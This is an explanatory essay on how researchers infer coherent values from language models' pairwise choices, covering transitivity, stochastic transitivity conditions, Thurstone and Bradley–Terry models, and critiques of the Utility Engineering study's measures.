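# What transitive choices by language models do and do not show about coherent values

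## Preferences, utility functions and choices that vary

Researchers measure the preferences of language models with a method that psychologists and economists have long used on people. They ask the model to choose between two options, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and then look for a scale of values that could have produced the choices. When a scale fits well, some researchers conclude that the model has coherent values. Whether that follows depends partly on what a preference is and partly on how to interpret different answers to the same question.

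In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known study of this kind, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models two short descriptions labelled A and B, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only one letter as a reply. The options ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In most experiments, they gave the model each prompt ten times. If a model chooses a kayak over a horse in seven of the ten replies, does it prefer the kayak?

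Ten answers are too few to settle that, because a fair coin splits ten tosses at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time. The order of the options could also explain the result. If the kayak was always option A, a model with a habit of answering "A" could produce the same count, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked each question with the options swapped. Even a firm leaning towards the kayak would concern only one pair. On the view behind these studies, answers are evidence of a preference when they fit with other answers. If the model chooses the kayak over the horse and the horse over ten dollars, it should also choose the kayak over ten dollars. An agent that ranked the three options would answer this way, while a coin would produce the same pattern only by chance.

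### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's comparison of one thing with another. A preference relation is the collection of an agent's comparisons over a set of options. For any two options x and y, the agent may find x at least as good as y, or y at least as good as x. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. If only one holds, the agent strictly prefers the option it ranks higher.

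An agent's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options x and y, it finds x at least as good as y, or y at least as good as x, or both. They are transitive if, whenever it finds x at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, it also finds x at least as good as z. An agent that prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x violates transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" when they are complete and transitive. Their definition has no other conditions, so a complete and transitive ranking with asteroid strikes at the top would also be coherent.

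Philosophers dispute both completeness and transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Transitivity can fail when differences are too small to notice. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet clearly prefers the unsweetened cup at one end to the sweetest at the other. Strict cycles can also arise when a different feature decides each comparison. For example, someone might prefer Christmas ornament box A to box B because of the red ball, box C to box A because of the blue ball, and box B to box C because of the green ball.

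The usual reason for caring about cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each improvement. If she starts with A, she can trade it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and finish with her original stamp and thirty cents less. Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

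A utility function assigns a number to every option so that the preferred option of any pair has the higher number. On a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* relies on counting. Suppose an agent prefers $500,000 to a kayak, a kayak to $10, and $500,000 to $10. The $500,000 beats two options, the kayak beats one and the $10 beats none, so the scores 2, 1 and 0 are a utility function. Counting works in general because of transitivity. If the agent prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x has a higher score. If the agent instead prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each option beats exactly one other and all three score 1. No other scoring would work, because x would need a higher number than y, y than z, and z than x.

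The scores 100, 3 and −8 would represent the same agent just as well as 2, 1 and 0. Economists call such a function ordinal because only the order of the scores matters. The scores do not show that the agent values the $500,000 twice as much as the kayak, or how strongly it prefers any option to another. Measuring the strength of its preferences requires further evidence, usually choices among lotteries.

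Choices among only a few options can easily be transitive by chance. Three options make three pairs, and if ties are not allowed, there are eight possible patterns of answers. Six are rankings and two are cycles, so an agent that made each choice by coin toss would appear transitive three times out of four. This is less likely with more options. Five options make ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns, of which 120 are rankings, and with ten options random choices would be transitive about once in ten million attempts. A ranking over many options is therefore good evidence that the choices are not random. It is much weaker evidence about what produces the ranking, since a trivial rule such as "choose the longer description" also yields transitive choices.

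### Fixed axioms and varying answers

Everything so far assumes that the agent always gives the same answer for a given pair, but the model sometimes chose the kayak and sometimes the horse. We can describe such choices by the choice probability p(x,y), the probability that the agent chooses x when offered x and y. Choosing the kayak in seven of ten answers gives an estimate of 0.7 for p(kayak, horse), but with so few answers, any value from about 0.35 to 0.93 is plausible. Transitivity is a condition on fixed preferences, so we can't say whether three choice probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 satisfy it until we specify how choice probabilities relate to preferences.

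In *Several Unresolved Conceptual Problems of Mathematical Psychology*, R. Duncan Luce (1997) observed that theorists knew a good deal about how to turn orderly comparisons into numbers, but only under the "totally unrealistic assumption that the data are noise free". Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, call the task of accounting for this noise Luce's challenge. They divide it into two steps, stating a probabilistic version of the transitivity axiom and then testing that version with suitable statistics.

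An obvious way to define preference when choices vary is to say that an agent prefers x to y if it chooses x more than half the time, and then to look for cycles among these majorities. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate how this test can go wrong with the story of Jim, a doctoral student who offers his adviser a choice of two places for each meeting. Over thirty offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library twenty times, the library over the coffee shop twenty times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre twenty times. Her majorities form a cycle, so Jim doubts her rationality.

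She explains that she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and always picks the nearer place. From Monday's building the order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. From Wednesday's it is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and from Friday's it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Her ranking is transitive every day, and each of the three majority preferences holds on two of the three days. Students of voting know this pattern as Condorcet's paradox, in which voters who each have a transitive ranking produce majority preferences that form a cycle. Here the rankings belong to one person on different days.

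Statistical evidence of a cycle can also be misleading. Suppose an agent is indifferent among three options and, when offered any two, chooses each with probability one half. If a researcher collects an odd number of answers for each pair, each majority is equally likely to favor either option, so the three majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time, however many answers are collected. Forced choice makes such cases more likely because respondents cannot express indifference or the lack of a view. As Regenwetter and colleagues point out, the format imposes completeness on every observed answer. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report that models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical cases, and may state that they are picking at random.

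### How researchers obtain choices from a language model

Researchers can estimate a person's choice probabilities only by asking the same question repeatedly. They can sample a language model in the same way, as Mazeika and colleagues did, by running a prompt repeatedly and counting the answers. But a language model also computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Researchers can therefore read the probabilities of the two answer tokens directly, without sampling.

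Either way, the result depends on a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are their odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. If the model gives "kayak" a probability of 0.7 and "horse" 0.3 at temperature 1, the probability of "kayak" rises to about 0.99 at temperature 0.2 and falls to about 0.6 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers "kayak" every time. For a fixed prompt, temperature never changes which answer is more likely, but it does change how often the other one turns up, so how firm a preference looks depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 1.

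Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, read choice probabilities directly from 20 models. They extracted the five most probable first tokens of each reply, kept the two that were valid answers, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. This removes sampling error, and with it much of the statistical half of Luce's challenge, but the axiom still needs a probabilistic version. Song and colleagues left out closed commercial models, partly because they could not get consistent output probabilities from them. The method also suits only models that answer at once. A model that first writes out its reasoning makes many random draws before it reaches an answer, so its first token is not the answer.

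For a given prompt, the probabilities are the same each time, and the seven-to-three split arises only when the software draws a token, so describing a model as wavering, or as noisy in its evaluations, takes some care. Chawla and colleagues say they mean only that a model behaves *as if* preference orderings generated its choices, and they imply nothing about the mechanism. Song and colleagues likewise say they are not trying to recover a cognitive process.

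### One noisy ranking, or several rankings in turn

There are two main ways to model an agent whose answers vary. According to the handbook chapter *Choice, preference, and utility* (2016), either preferences are fixed and responses are probabilistic, or preferences are probabilistic and determine the responses.

In the model of one ranking plus noise, the agent has a single order of the options and sometimes answers against it. A simple version needs no utilities. *Do large language models rank moral values* (2026) tests whether models have a fixed order of seven moral principles by requiring that, for every pair, the model's judgement of which violation is worse agrees with the order at least a set share of the time, with one half as the most lenient threshold. Richer versions give each option a value and add random noise to it at every choice, so that options close in value change places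 often and distant ones hardly ever. The higher option is still chosen at least half the time in every pair, so Jim's adviser could appear only as a fluke of small samples.

If an agent has several rankings that take turns, it follows one complete ranking without error at each choice, but the ranking varies between occasions. Chawla and colleagues give a reason to expect something similar in language models. Developers train them on text by millions of people with incompatible values, then adjust them with feedback from many annotators who may not share a standard either. Chawla and colleagues' own statistical model combines varying rankings with noise by using several rankings that are each noisy. A single noisy ranking and several rankings that take turns put different conditions on choice probabilities. As Song and colleagues note, a set of choices can meet the condition that majority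 preferences contain no cycles but fail the condition for rankings that take turns, or the reverse.

The term "random utility model" has a narrow and a broad sense. Chawla and colleagues use it narrowly, for models in which every option has one fixed value and each choice adds independent noise from the same distribution to every value. *Equal-noise utility model* is a clearer name for these. In the broad sense, the term means a *mixture of rankings*, in which the agent draws one complete ranking from a probability distribution at each choice and follows it. Luce used the term for the models that the mathematician H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak proposed in 1960. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* by Kalenscher and colleagues, describe Block and Marschak's model as a random preference model of transitive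 rankings. The broad sense includes the narrow one, because adding fresh noise to every option's value and sorting the results also produces a new ranking at each choice. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which they also call a random utility model, allows each option its own amount of noise, so it fits only the broad sense. The random utility models that Chawla and colleagues reject are the equal-noise kind, and the mixture they propose instead is a random utility model in the broad sense.

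## Utility models fitted to language models' choices

Mazeika and colleagues questioned 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary, about pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Besides outcomes involving kayaks and asteroids, the list included a 10% fall in global poverty, a job as a fry cook at McDonald's, three hours spent on an infographic about the history of mathematics, and Japanese citizenship for a selection of AIs. The prompt introduced each pair as "observations about the state of the world".

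Strictly speaking, the models were choosing between pieces of news, and the value of news depends on what one already believes. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured might rank "cancer has been cured" low. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation of the study, though they saw little distortion from it in practice.

Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, roughly 7%, and used earlier answers to decide what to ask next. At twenty answers per pair, ten in each presentation order, a full survey would need about two and a half million answers from every model.

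The procedure starts by comparing every outcome with two random others and fitting a rough set of utilities. Then it searches the untried pairs for those whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, asks the model about 500 of them, refits, and repeats. Comparing a kayak with a horse is more informative than comparing a kayak with an asteroid, because a handful of earlier answers already predict the result of the second comparison. Mazeika and colleagues report that this method gives more accurate utilities than the same number of random questions. They tested the fit, however, on random pairs that were not used in the fitting.

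### The unequal-noise Thurstone model

The utility model itself goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published it in 1927. At each choice, every option receives a random value from its own normal distribution (a bell curve), and the agent picks the option with the higher value. Option x has a mean μx, which serves as its utility, and a standard deviation σx, which measures how much its value varies from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is then

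p(x,y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, so Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, with a mean equal to the difference of their means and a variance equal to the sum of their variances. The agent chooses x whenever this difference is above zero, which gives the formula.

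Suppose the kayak has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.6, and the horse has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.8. The difference has mean 0.6 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the agent would choose the kayak with probability p(kayak, horse) = Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. If the horse's standard deviation were 2.4 instead, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 2.47 and the probability would fall to 0.60. Larger standard deviations move the probability closer to one half, but the option with the higher mean is always more likely to be chosen.

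The fitted means therefore always form a ranking, so the model cannot reproduce a cycle among majority choices. Any such cycles in the data show up as errors.

Fitting the model involves finding the 500 means and 500 variances that bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the observed shares. Only the relative values of the means matter, since adding the same number to every mean changes no probability. Temperature had very little effect on the means. For OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, means fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. This is expected, since temperature never changes which answer is more likely.

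### Three measures and their trends

Mazeika and colleagues used three measures of coherence. The first is decisiveness, which they call average confidence. For each pair of outcomes, they took the share of answers that went to the option the model chose more often, then averaged these shares. If a model splits its answers 18 to 2, its confidence on that pair is 90%. They treat rising confidence as a sign of emerging completeness. The second is transitivity, which they measured by sampling sets of three outcomes (triads) and estimating the probability that the preferences among them form a cycle. The third is held-out accuracy, the share of pairs not used in fitting for which the model more often chose the option with the higher fitted utility.

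GPT-4o had an average confidence of 90.3% and a held-out accuracy of 92.0%. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same utility model to coin tosses, the figures were 58.7% and 50.3%. The average confidence for coin tosses is above 50% because twenty tosses seldom split ten to ten, and the more frequent side comes up 11.8 times on average.

The paper gives cycle rates as logarithms, and GPT-4o's figure of −1.61 corresponds to about 2.5% of triads. This does not quite fit the accompanying text, in which the rate drops "below 1%" for the largest models, because GPT-4o ranks highest in the paper's ordering of models by capability. The coin-toss figure corresponds to about 33%, although three choices made by independent coin tosses would form a cycle only 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues do not explain the calculation in enough detail to resolve either discrepancy, but neither is large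 enough to change the finding that GPT-4o's cycle rate is far below chance.

All three measures improve with what the paper calls scale. Its graphs measure scale by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, not by the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Across the models, MMLU scores correlated at 0.87 with confidence, 0.76 with held-out accuracy and −0.79 with the logarithm of the cycle rate.

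Mazeika and colleagues write that they are the first to establish that language models have "meaningful values" in the sense used in decision theory, and that AIs "are acquiring their own goals and values". In the first version of the paper, they concluded that models have "genuine internal utilities", but they dropped the word "genuine" from the NeurIPS conference version. A summary for general readers in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* describes language models as "systematically ranking outcomes and optimizing for internally learned values". Mazeika and colleagues also offer evidence from lotteries, open-ended questions and the models' internal activations, but their claim that the preferences are coherent rests mainly on the three measures.

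They reason that random answers about hundreds of outcomes would almost never fit a utility model well, so a good fit can distinguish answers generated by an underlying utility function from random ones. The coin-toss results confirm the premise, but randomness is only one alternative to a utility function. How much the good fit supports the conclusion therefore depends on what else could score as well on the three measures.

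### What decisiveness and cycle rates detect

Decisiveness is an odd proxy for completeness, because an agent that is indifferent between every pair of options would score no better than a coin flip, even though its preferences are complete (it finds each option at least as good as the other). An agent with cyclic preferences could also score 100%. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They note that confident preferences might still be "merely random arrangements", so they then measure cycles.

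The cycle rate, however, depends on decisiveness. Take one answer for each of the three pairs among x, y and z. The answers form a cycle if x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, or if all three results go the other way. If the answers are independent, the probability of a cycle is

p(x,y) · p(y,z) · p(z,x) + p(y,x) · p(z,y) · p(x,z)

When all the probabilities are 0.5, each product is 0.125 and the total is 25%. If the agent instead ranks x above y above z and chooses the higher option with probability 0.8 in every pair, the first product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and the second is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032, for a total of 16%. With 0.99 in place of 0.8, the total is about 1%. If the agent follows its ranking with the same probability p in all three pairs, the cycle rate is p(1 − p).

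When the probability that an agent picks its higher-ranked option rises from 0.8 to 0.99, its ranking and majority choices stay the same, but its cycle rate falls by a factor of sixteen. Lowering a language model's temperature from 1 to 0.3 would have this effect, since it turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.99. So more capable models may show fewer cycles partly because they give the same answer more consistently, which the confidence measure already captures. The fall in cycles and the rise in confidence are therefore not independent evidence of coherence.

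It is hard to say how large this part is. If Mazeika and colleagues compared majorities of twenty answers rather than single answers, most of this noise would disappear, because an option chosen with probability 0.8 almost never loses a majority of twenty. Cycles would then come mainly from near-ties and real cyclic preferences, so the falling rate of cycles would be better evidence of transitivity.

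The choice of outcomes also affects how often cycles can appear. In a cycle, each of the three options wins exactly once, so an option that loses to both of the others rules one out. For example, a model that always rejects the asteroid will never produce a cycle among the asteroid, the kayak and the horse, even if it chooses between the kayak and the horse at random. Many triads will contain such an option when the list of outcomes ranges from global devastation to the discovery of a new species in the Amazon.

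Easy comparisons alone can produce high scores on these measures. A hypothetical agent could sort the 500 outcomes into five equal grades, from terrible to wonderful, then always choose the outcome with the higher grade and toss a coin when the grades are the same. Two random outcomes share a grade about one time in five, so held-out accuracy would be about 90%, and average confidence, with twenty answers per pair, about 92%. A cycle can occur only when three outcomes all share a grade. That happens in about 4% of random triads, and a quarter of those would be cyclic, so the overall cycle rate would be about 1%. These figures are close to GPT-4o's, and the cycle rate is lower.

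Such an agent does have coherent preferences by Mazeika and colleagues' definition, which allows indifference within a grade, so its high scores are not a mistake. But it only sorts the 500 outcomes into five grades, and the three measures do not distinguish this from a full ranking. The comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4o, since the adaptive procedure favors close pairs. If GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3% includes those pairs, it is more impressive than the same figure would be on random pairs.

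The difference matters most for findings that depend on close comparisons. The best known are the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues estimate between goods such as lives in different countries. They ask about various quantities of each good, fit a curve in which utility grows with the logarithm of the quantity, and find the amounts with equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* later used a similar method. An exchange rate marks the point where the model is indifferent, so it depends on close comparisons, which contribute least to a high overall accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues also check how well each logarithmic curve fits and discard the poor ones, and that check is more relevant to the exchange rates than the 92% accuracy.

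### What held-out accuracy detects

Held-out accuracy is the most demanding of the three measures because it tests the utilities on answers that were not used to fit them. If a model's majority choices contained many cycles, no set of utilities could score well, because any ranking gets at least one pair wrong in a cycle of three. GPT-4o's score of 92% on random pairs therefore shows that its majority choices come close to a single order, at least at a coarse level.

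The accuracy measure ignores the size of each majority. Suppose the utility model predicts that GPT-4o will choose the kayak over the horse 51% of the time, and GPT-4o chooses it in all twenty answers. The prediction counts as correct, although it is off by 49 percentage points. A prediction of 52% would count as wrong if GPT-4o chose the kayak in nine of the twenty answers, an error of only 7 points. The 500 fitted standard deviations do not affect the score, since the option with the higher mean is always the predicted winner. High accuracy therefore supports the order of the fitted means, but does not show whether the kind of noise Thurstone described produced the observed percentages.

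This limits what we can infer from accuracy about the process behind the choices. For example, an agent might follow one of several rankings on each occasion. The rankings all put the asteroid last and world peace near the top, but they differ over kayaks and horses. A single set of utilities would predict most of the agent's majority choices, and the disagreements among its rankings would appear only in the percentages.

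It is also unclear how good 92% is. Even an agent with perfectly transitive preferences and a little noise in its answers would fall short of 100%, because twenty answers sometimes give the wrong majority when two options are nearly equal. Mazeika and colleagues compare GPT-4o with coin tosses but not with a simulated agent of this kind. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the missing 8% consists entirely of near-ties or includes pairs on which the model consistently contradicts its own ranking. Breaking down the errors by the size of the majority would help to distinguish these cases.

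### Later studies that use the method

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. He began with 48 principles for using AI in teaching, which came out of a workshop with ten experts and were then rated by a panel of 23. For each principle he wrote three short scenarios, one that followed it, one neutral and one that went against it. This made 144 scenarios and 10,296 pairs, few enough to ask the model about every pair ten times, five in each order.

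GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times for 74% of the pairs. Of 10,000 random triads, 22 were cyclic, and the fitted utilities matched the majority choice in 92.79% of pairs. Software that adapts itself for visually impaired learners and a tutor that encourages unusual ideas ranked near the top. A scenario that presented Western culture as superior came last by a wide margin. Autenrieth reads the low rate of cycles as a sign of a "highly coherent value system".

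His accuracy figure is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 92.0%, because he reports it for the same pairs he used to fit the utilities. This probably raises the figure only modestly, since a model with 288 parameters has limited capacity to overfit 10,296 pairs. The built-in contrast between good, neutral and bad scenarios is a bigger concern, because it guarantees many easy comparisons.

Easy comparisons do not fully explain GPT-5.1's consistency. If the model had preferred every scenario that followed a principle to every neutral one, and every neutral one to every scenario that broke a principle, but chosen at random within each group, about 2.7% of triads would have been cyclic. The actual rate was 0.22%, so its choices must be considerably more ordered than this three-way division. Autenrieth's measures do not show where the extra order comes from. It might reflect a finer ranking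 of educational principles, or some of the scenarios that break a principle might sound much worse than others.

Autenrieth uses the fitted preferences to compare GPT-5.1 with the experts, and argues that GPT-5.1 takes definite positions where the experts disagree. His main example is emotion. The experts reached no consensus on any of the four principles about emotional and aesthetic experience, but GPT-5.1 chose scenarios from this group in 60% of the comparisons they appeared in, more than for any other group. That average includes the neutral and negative scenarios, so a group whose negative scenarios happened to be mild would score well even if GPT-5.1 gave the topic no special priority. A good overall fit cannot rule this out, because the utilities are fitted to particular sentences and not to the principles behind them.

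Comparisons between two attractive options give less uniform results. The Alignment Forum post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* uses questions that each let a model express either of two values, from a list of 3,302 that includes copyright respect, dramatic craft and self-preservation. An automated grader scores how strongly the reply expresses each value. The post then fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons. This is an equal-noise utility model in which the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their fixed utilities. Over fifty random splits, each with 90% of the comparisons used for fitting, held-out accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4.

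The same analysis found that the value rankings of Claude, Anthropic's model, were negatively correlated with those of Grok. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that models' utilities tended to grow more alike as the models became more capable. This difference in findings proves little by itself, because the two studies differ in many ways, including the use of a grader and of free-form replies. But one would expect it if much of the agreement between models, like much of the accuracy of the utility model fitted to each one, came from outcomes that nearly any model would rank the same way.

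## What each transitivity condition implies

Suppose a language model chooses a kayak over a horse 90% of the time and the horse over ten dollars 80% of the time. Researchers have used at least four standards for how often it must then choose the kayak over the ten dollars for its choices to count as transitive. For these numbers, the minimums are 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The standards differ because they fit different accounts of why the model's answers vary.

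Call the kayak x, the horse y and the ten dollars z. Three of the standards apply whenever p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least 1/2. *Weak stochastic transitivity* then requires p(x,z) to be at least 1/2, *moderate stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z), and *strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least the larger. The remaining standard, the *triangle inequality*, applies to any three options, whatever their choice probabilities:

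p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1

The triples in this table give p(x,y), p(y,z) and p(x,z) in that order.

| Condition | Lowest p(x,z) if the others are 0.9 and 0.8 | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 0.5 | (0.9, 0.8, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Triangle inequality | 0.7 | (0.9, 0.8, 0.75) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | 0.8 | (0.9, 0.8, 0.85) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.75) |
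| Strong stochastic transitivity | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.8, 0.95) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.85) |

Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which implies weak transitivity. Moderate transitivity is much stricter than weak transitivity. In an example from *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023), p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both 0.95. Weak transitivity then allows p(x,z) to be 0.51, while moderate transitivity requires at least 0.95. He and Natenzon also count the possible orderings of the choice probabilities by size when the majority choices form a ranking. Moderate transitivity allows four of the six orderings with three options, fewer than a quarter with four options, and fewer than one in seventeen with five.

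Moderate transitivity also implies the triangle inequality. If p(x,z) is at least the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z), then p(x,y) + p(y,z) - p(x,z) is at most the larger of the two, which cannot exceed 1. For the same options in reverse order, the triangle inequality requires p(x,z) to be no more than p(x,y) + p(y,z). This holds whenever p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least 1/2, because their sum is then at least 1.

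### Equal noise and strong transitivity

In an equal-noise utility model, the probability of choosing x over y depends only on the difference between their utilities, so p(x,y) = F(μx − μy) for some increasing function F with F(0) = 1/2. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes the two standard versions. Thurstone's model with equal variances uses the normal cumulative distribution function Φ as F, and the Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function, which has a similar shape.

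Such models always satisfy strong transitivity. If p(x,y) and p(y,z) are at least 1/2, then μx is at least μy, and μy is at least μz. The difference μx − μz is therefore at least as large as both μx − μy and μy − μz, so p(x,z) is at least as large as both p(x,y) and p(y,z).

The standard versions also predict p(x,z) exactly. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply. The kayak beats the horse at 9 to 1 and the horse beats the ten dollars at 4 to 1, so the kayak should beat the ten dollars at 36 to 1, or 97% of the time. The normal version gives 98%. Cattelan's example data on 303 Viennese economics students choosing where to spend a semester abroad come close to this rule. Among students with a preference in each pair, London beat Paris by 186 to 91 and Paris beat Stockholm by 203 to 70. Multiplying the odds predicts that 86% would choose London over Stockholm, and 88% did.

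Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two possible cycles among three options are also equally likely. An agent that follows one ranking but makes errors at the same rate in every pair does not fit this model. If its error rate is 20%, one cycle is four times as likely as the other. This agent chooses the higher-ranked option in each pair with probability 0.8. These probabilities satisfy all four conditions, but no equal-noise model with a strictly increasing F could produce them, because p(x,z) would have to exceed 0.8. So even strong transitivity does not show that an equal-noise model is correct.

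Many agents fail strong transitivity for understandable reasons. He and Natenzon retell an example credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child always picks it over the plain bicycle, but still hesitates between it and the pony. If p(bicycle with bell, bicycle) = 1 and p(bicycle, pony) = 1/2, strong transitivity requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time. Moderate transitivity requires the child to do so only at least half the time.

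Experiments have also found choices that satisfy moderate transitivity but violate strong transitivity. The psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates picked the largest rectangle 85% of the time against a slightly smaller one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time against one of a different shape. The two smaller rectangles had the same area, and the inmates split evenly between them. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, preferred male B to male A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in 69%.

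Strong transitivity fails in these cases because some pairs are harder to compare than others. According to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), the condition fits choices that vary only with the options' positions on a single scale. A bicycle and a pony may be equally attractive, but they differ in many more ways than two bicycles do.

### Unequal noise and moderate transitivity

The unequal-noise Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models, can accommodate some of these cases. Write d(x,y) for √(σx² + σy²), the denominator in its formula, so that p(x,y) = Φ((μx − μy) / d(x,y)). This quantity behaves like a distance, since the direct route from x to z is never longer than the route through y:

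d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z)

Squaring both sides shows this. The left side becomes σx² + σz², and the right side becomes σx² + 2σy² + σz² + 2·d(x,y)·d(y,z), which is at least as large. This is the triangle inequality of ordinary geometry, which is different from the condition on choice probabilities with the same name.

Moderate transitivity follows in a few lines, by an argument that He and Natenzon trace to Henry Halff's work in 1976. Suppose p(x,y) and p(y,z) are at least 1/2, and let m be the smaller of the two ratios (μx − μy) / d(x,y) and (μy − μz) / d(y,z). Then μx − μy is at least m·d(x,y), and μy − μz is at least m·d(y,z). Adding these gives

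μx − μz ≥ m·[d(x,y) + d(y,z)] ≥ m·d(x,z)

The ratio for x and z is therefore at least m, so p(x,z) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.

It need not be as large as the larger one. Let the means of x, y and z be 1, 0.5 and 0, and their standard deviations 0.1, 0.1 and 3. Then

p(x,y) = Φ(0.5 / 0.141) ≈ 0.9998

p(y,z) = Φ(0.5 / 3.002) ≈ 0.57

p(x,z) = Φ(1 / 3.002) ≈ 0.63

Strong transitivity would require p(x,z) to be at least 0.9998. Here x almost always beats y, but the value of z varies so much that x is only slightly more likely than y to beat z.

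He and Natenzon prove a more general result about moderate utility models, in which the choice probability depends on the difference in utility divided by a distance between the two options. The distance can be any measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Apart from borderline ties, choice probabilities satisfy moderate transitivity exactly when some moderate utility model fits them. If the distance need not obey the triangle inequality, the models guarantee only weak transitivity. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists equal-noise models and several other common models as special cases of moderate utility.

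The unequal-noise Thurstone model is a narrower special case because it assigns noise to each option rather than to each pair. Suppose Savage's child can also have a pony with a bell. The bell adds the same utility to either gift, and the child chooses each gift with the bell over the same gift without it 98% of the time. To fit these choices, the noise in all four options must be small compared with the value of a bell. The model then predicts that the child will choose the bicycle with the bell over the plain pony more than 90% of the time, even if the child does so only slightly more than half the time.

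A similar problem could affect the exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues estimated. Suppose a language model nearly always chooses saving more lives over saving fewer within one country, but chooses less consistently when the lives are in different countries. The unequal-noise Thurstone model might not reproduce both patterns. Held-out accuracy could miss the problem because it ignores the size of each majority.

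### Mixtures of rankings and the triangle inequality

In 1960 Block and Marschak proved that drawing a complete ranking at each choice is equivalent to drawing a utility for every option from any joint distribution that rules out ties. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) explains this result. The equivalence holds even if the noise in different options is unequal or correlated, so both of Thurstone's models above are mixtures of rankings.

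Every such mixture obeys the triangle inequality. For example, if the agent ranks the kayak below the horse on 10% of occasions and the horse below the ten dollars on 20%, then on at least 70% of occasions it ranks the kayak above the horse and the horse above the ten dollars, and therefore the kayak above the ten dollars. In general, p(x,z) must be at least p(x,y) + p(y,z) − 1, which is the triangle inequality rearranged.

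Another way to see the condition is to consider the statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x". Any ranking makes either one or two of them true, so the average number true across a mixture lies between 1 and 2:

1 ≤ p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) ≤ 2

When every underlying ranking is transitive, the majorities in a cycle can't all be arbitrarily large. In a cycle of three options, they can't all exceed two thirds. Jim's adviser, who always chose the meeting place nearest her classroom, reached this limit, with all three majorities at exactly two thirds. Longer cycles can have larger majorities. If an agent ranks ten options and moves the top one to the bottom on each new occasion, then over ten occasions each option beats the next one in the original ranking nine times, and the last beats the first nine times.

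The same limits apply to Condorcet's voting paradox, with voters in place of days. *Risky decision making* credits May (1954) with observing that a mixture of preferences can look intransitive. It adds that such a mixture could have produced choices that Tversky (1969) read as intransitive in a test of weak stochastic transitivity.

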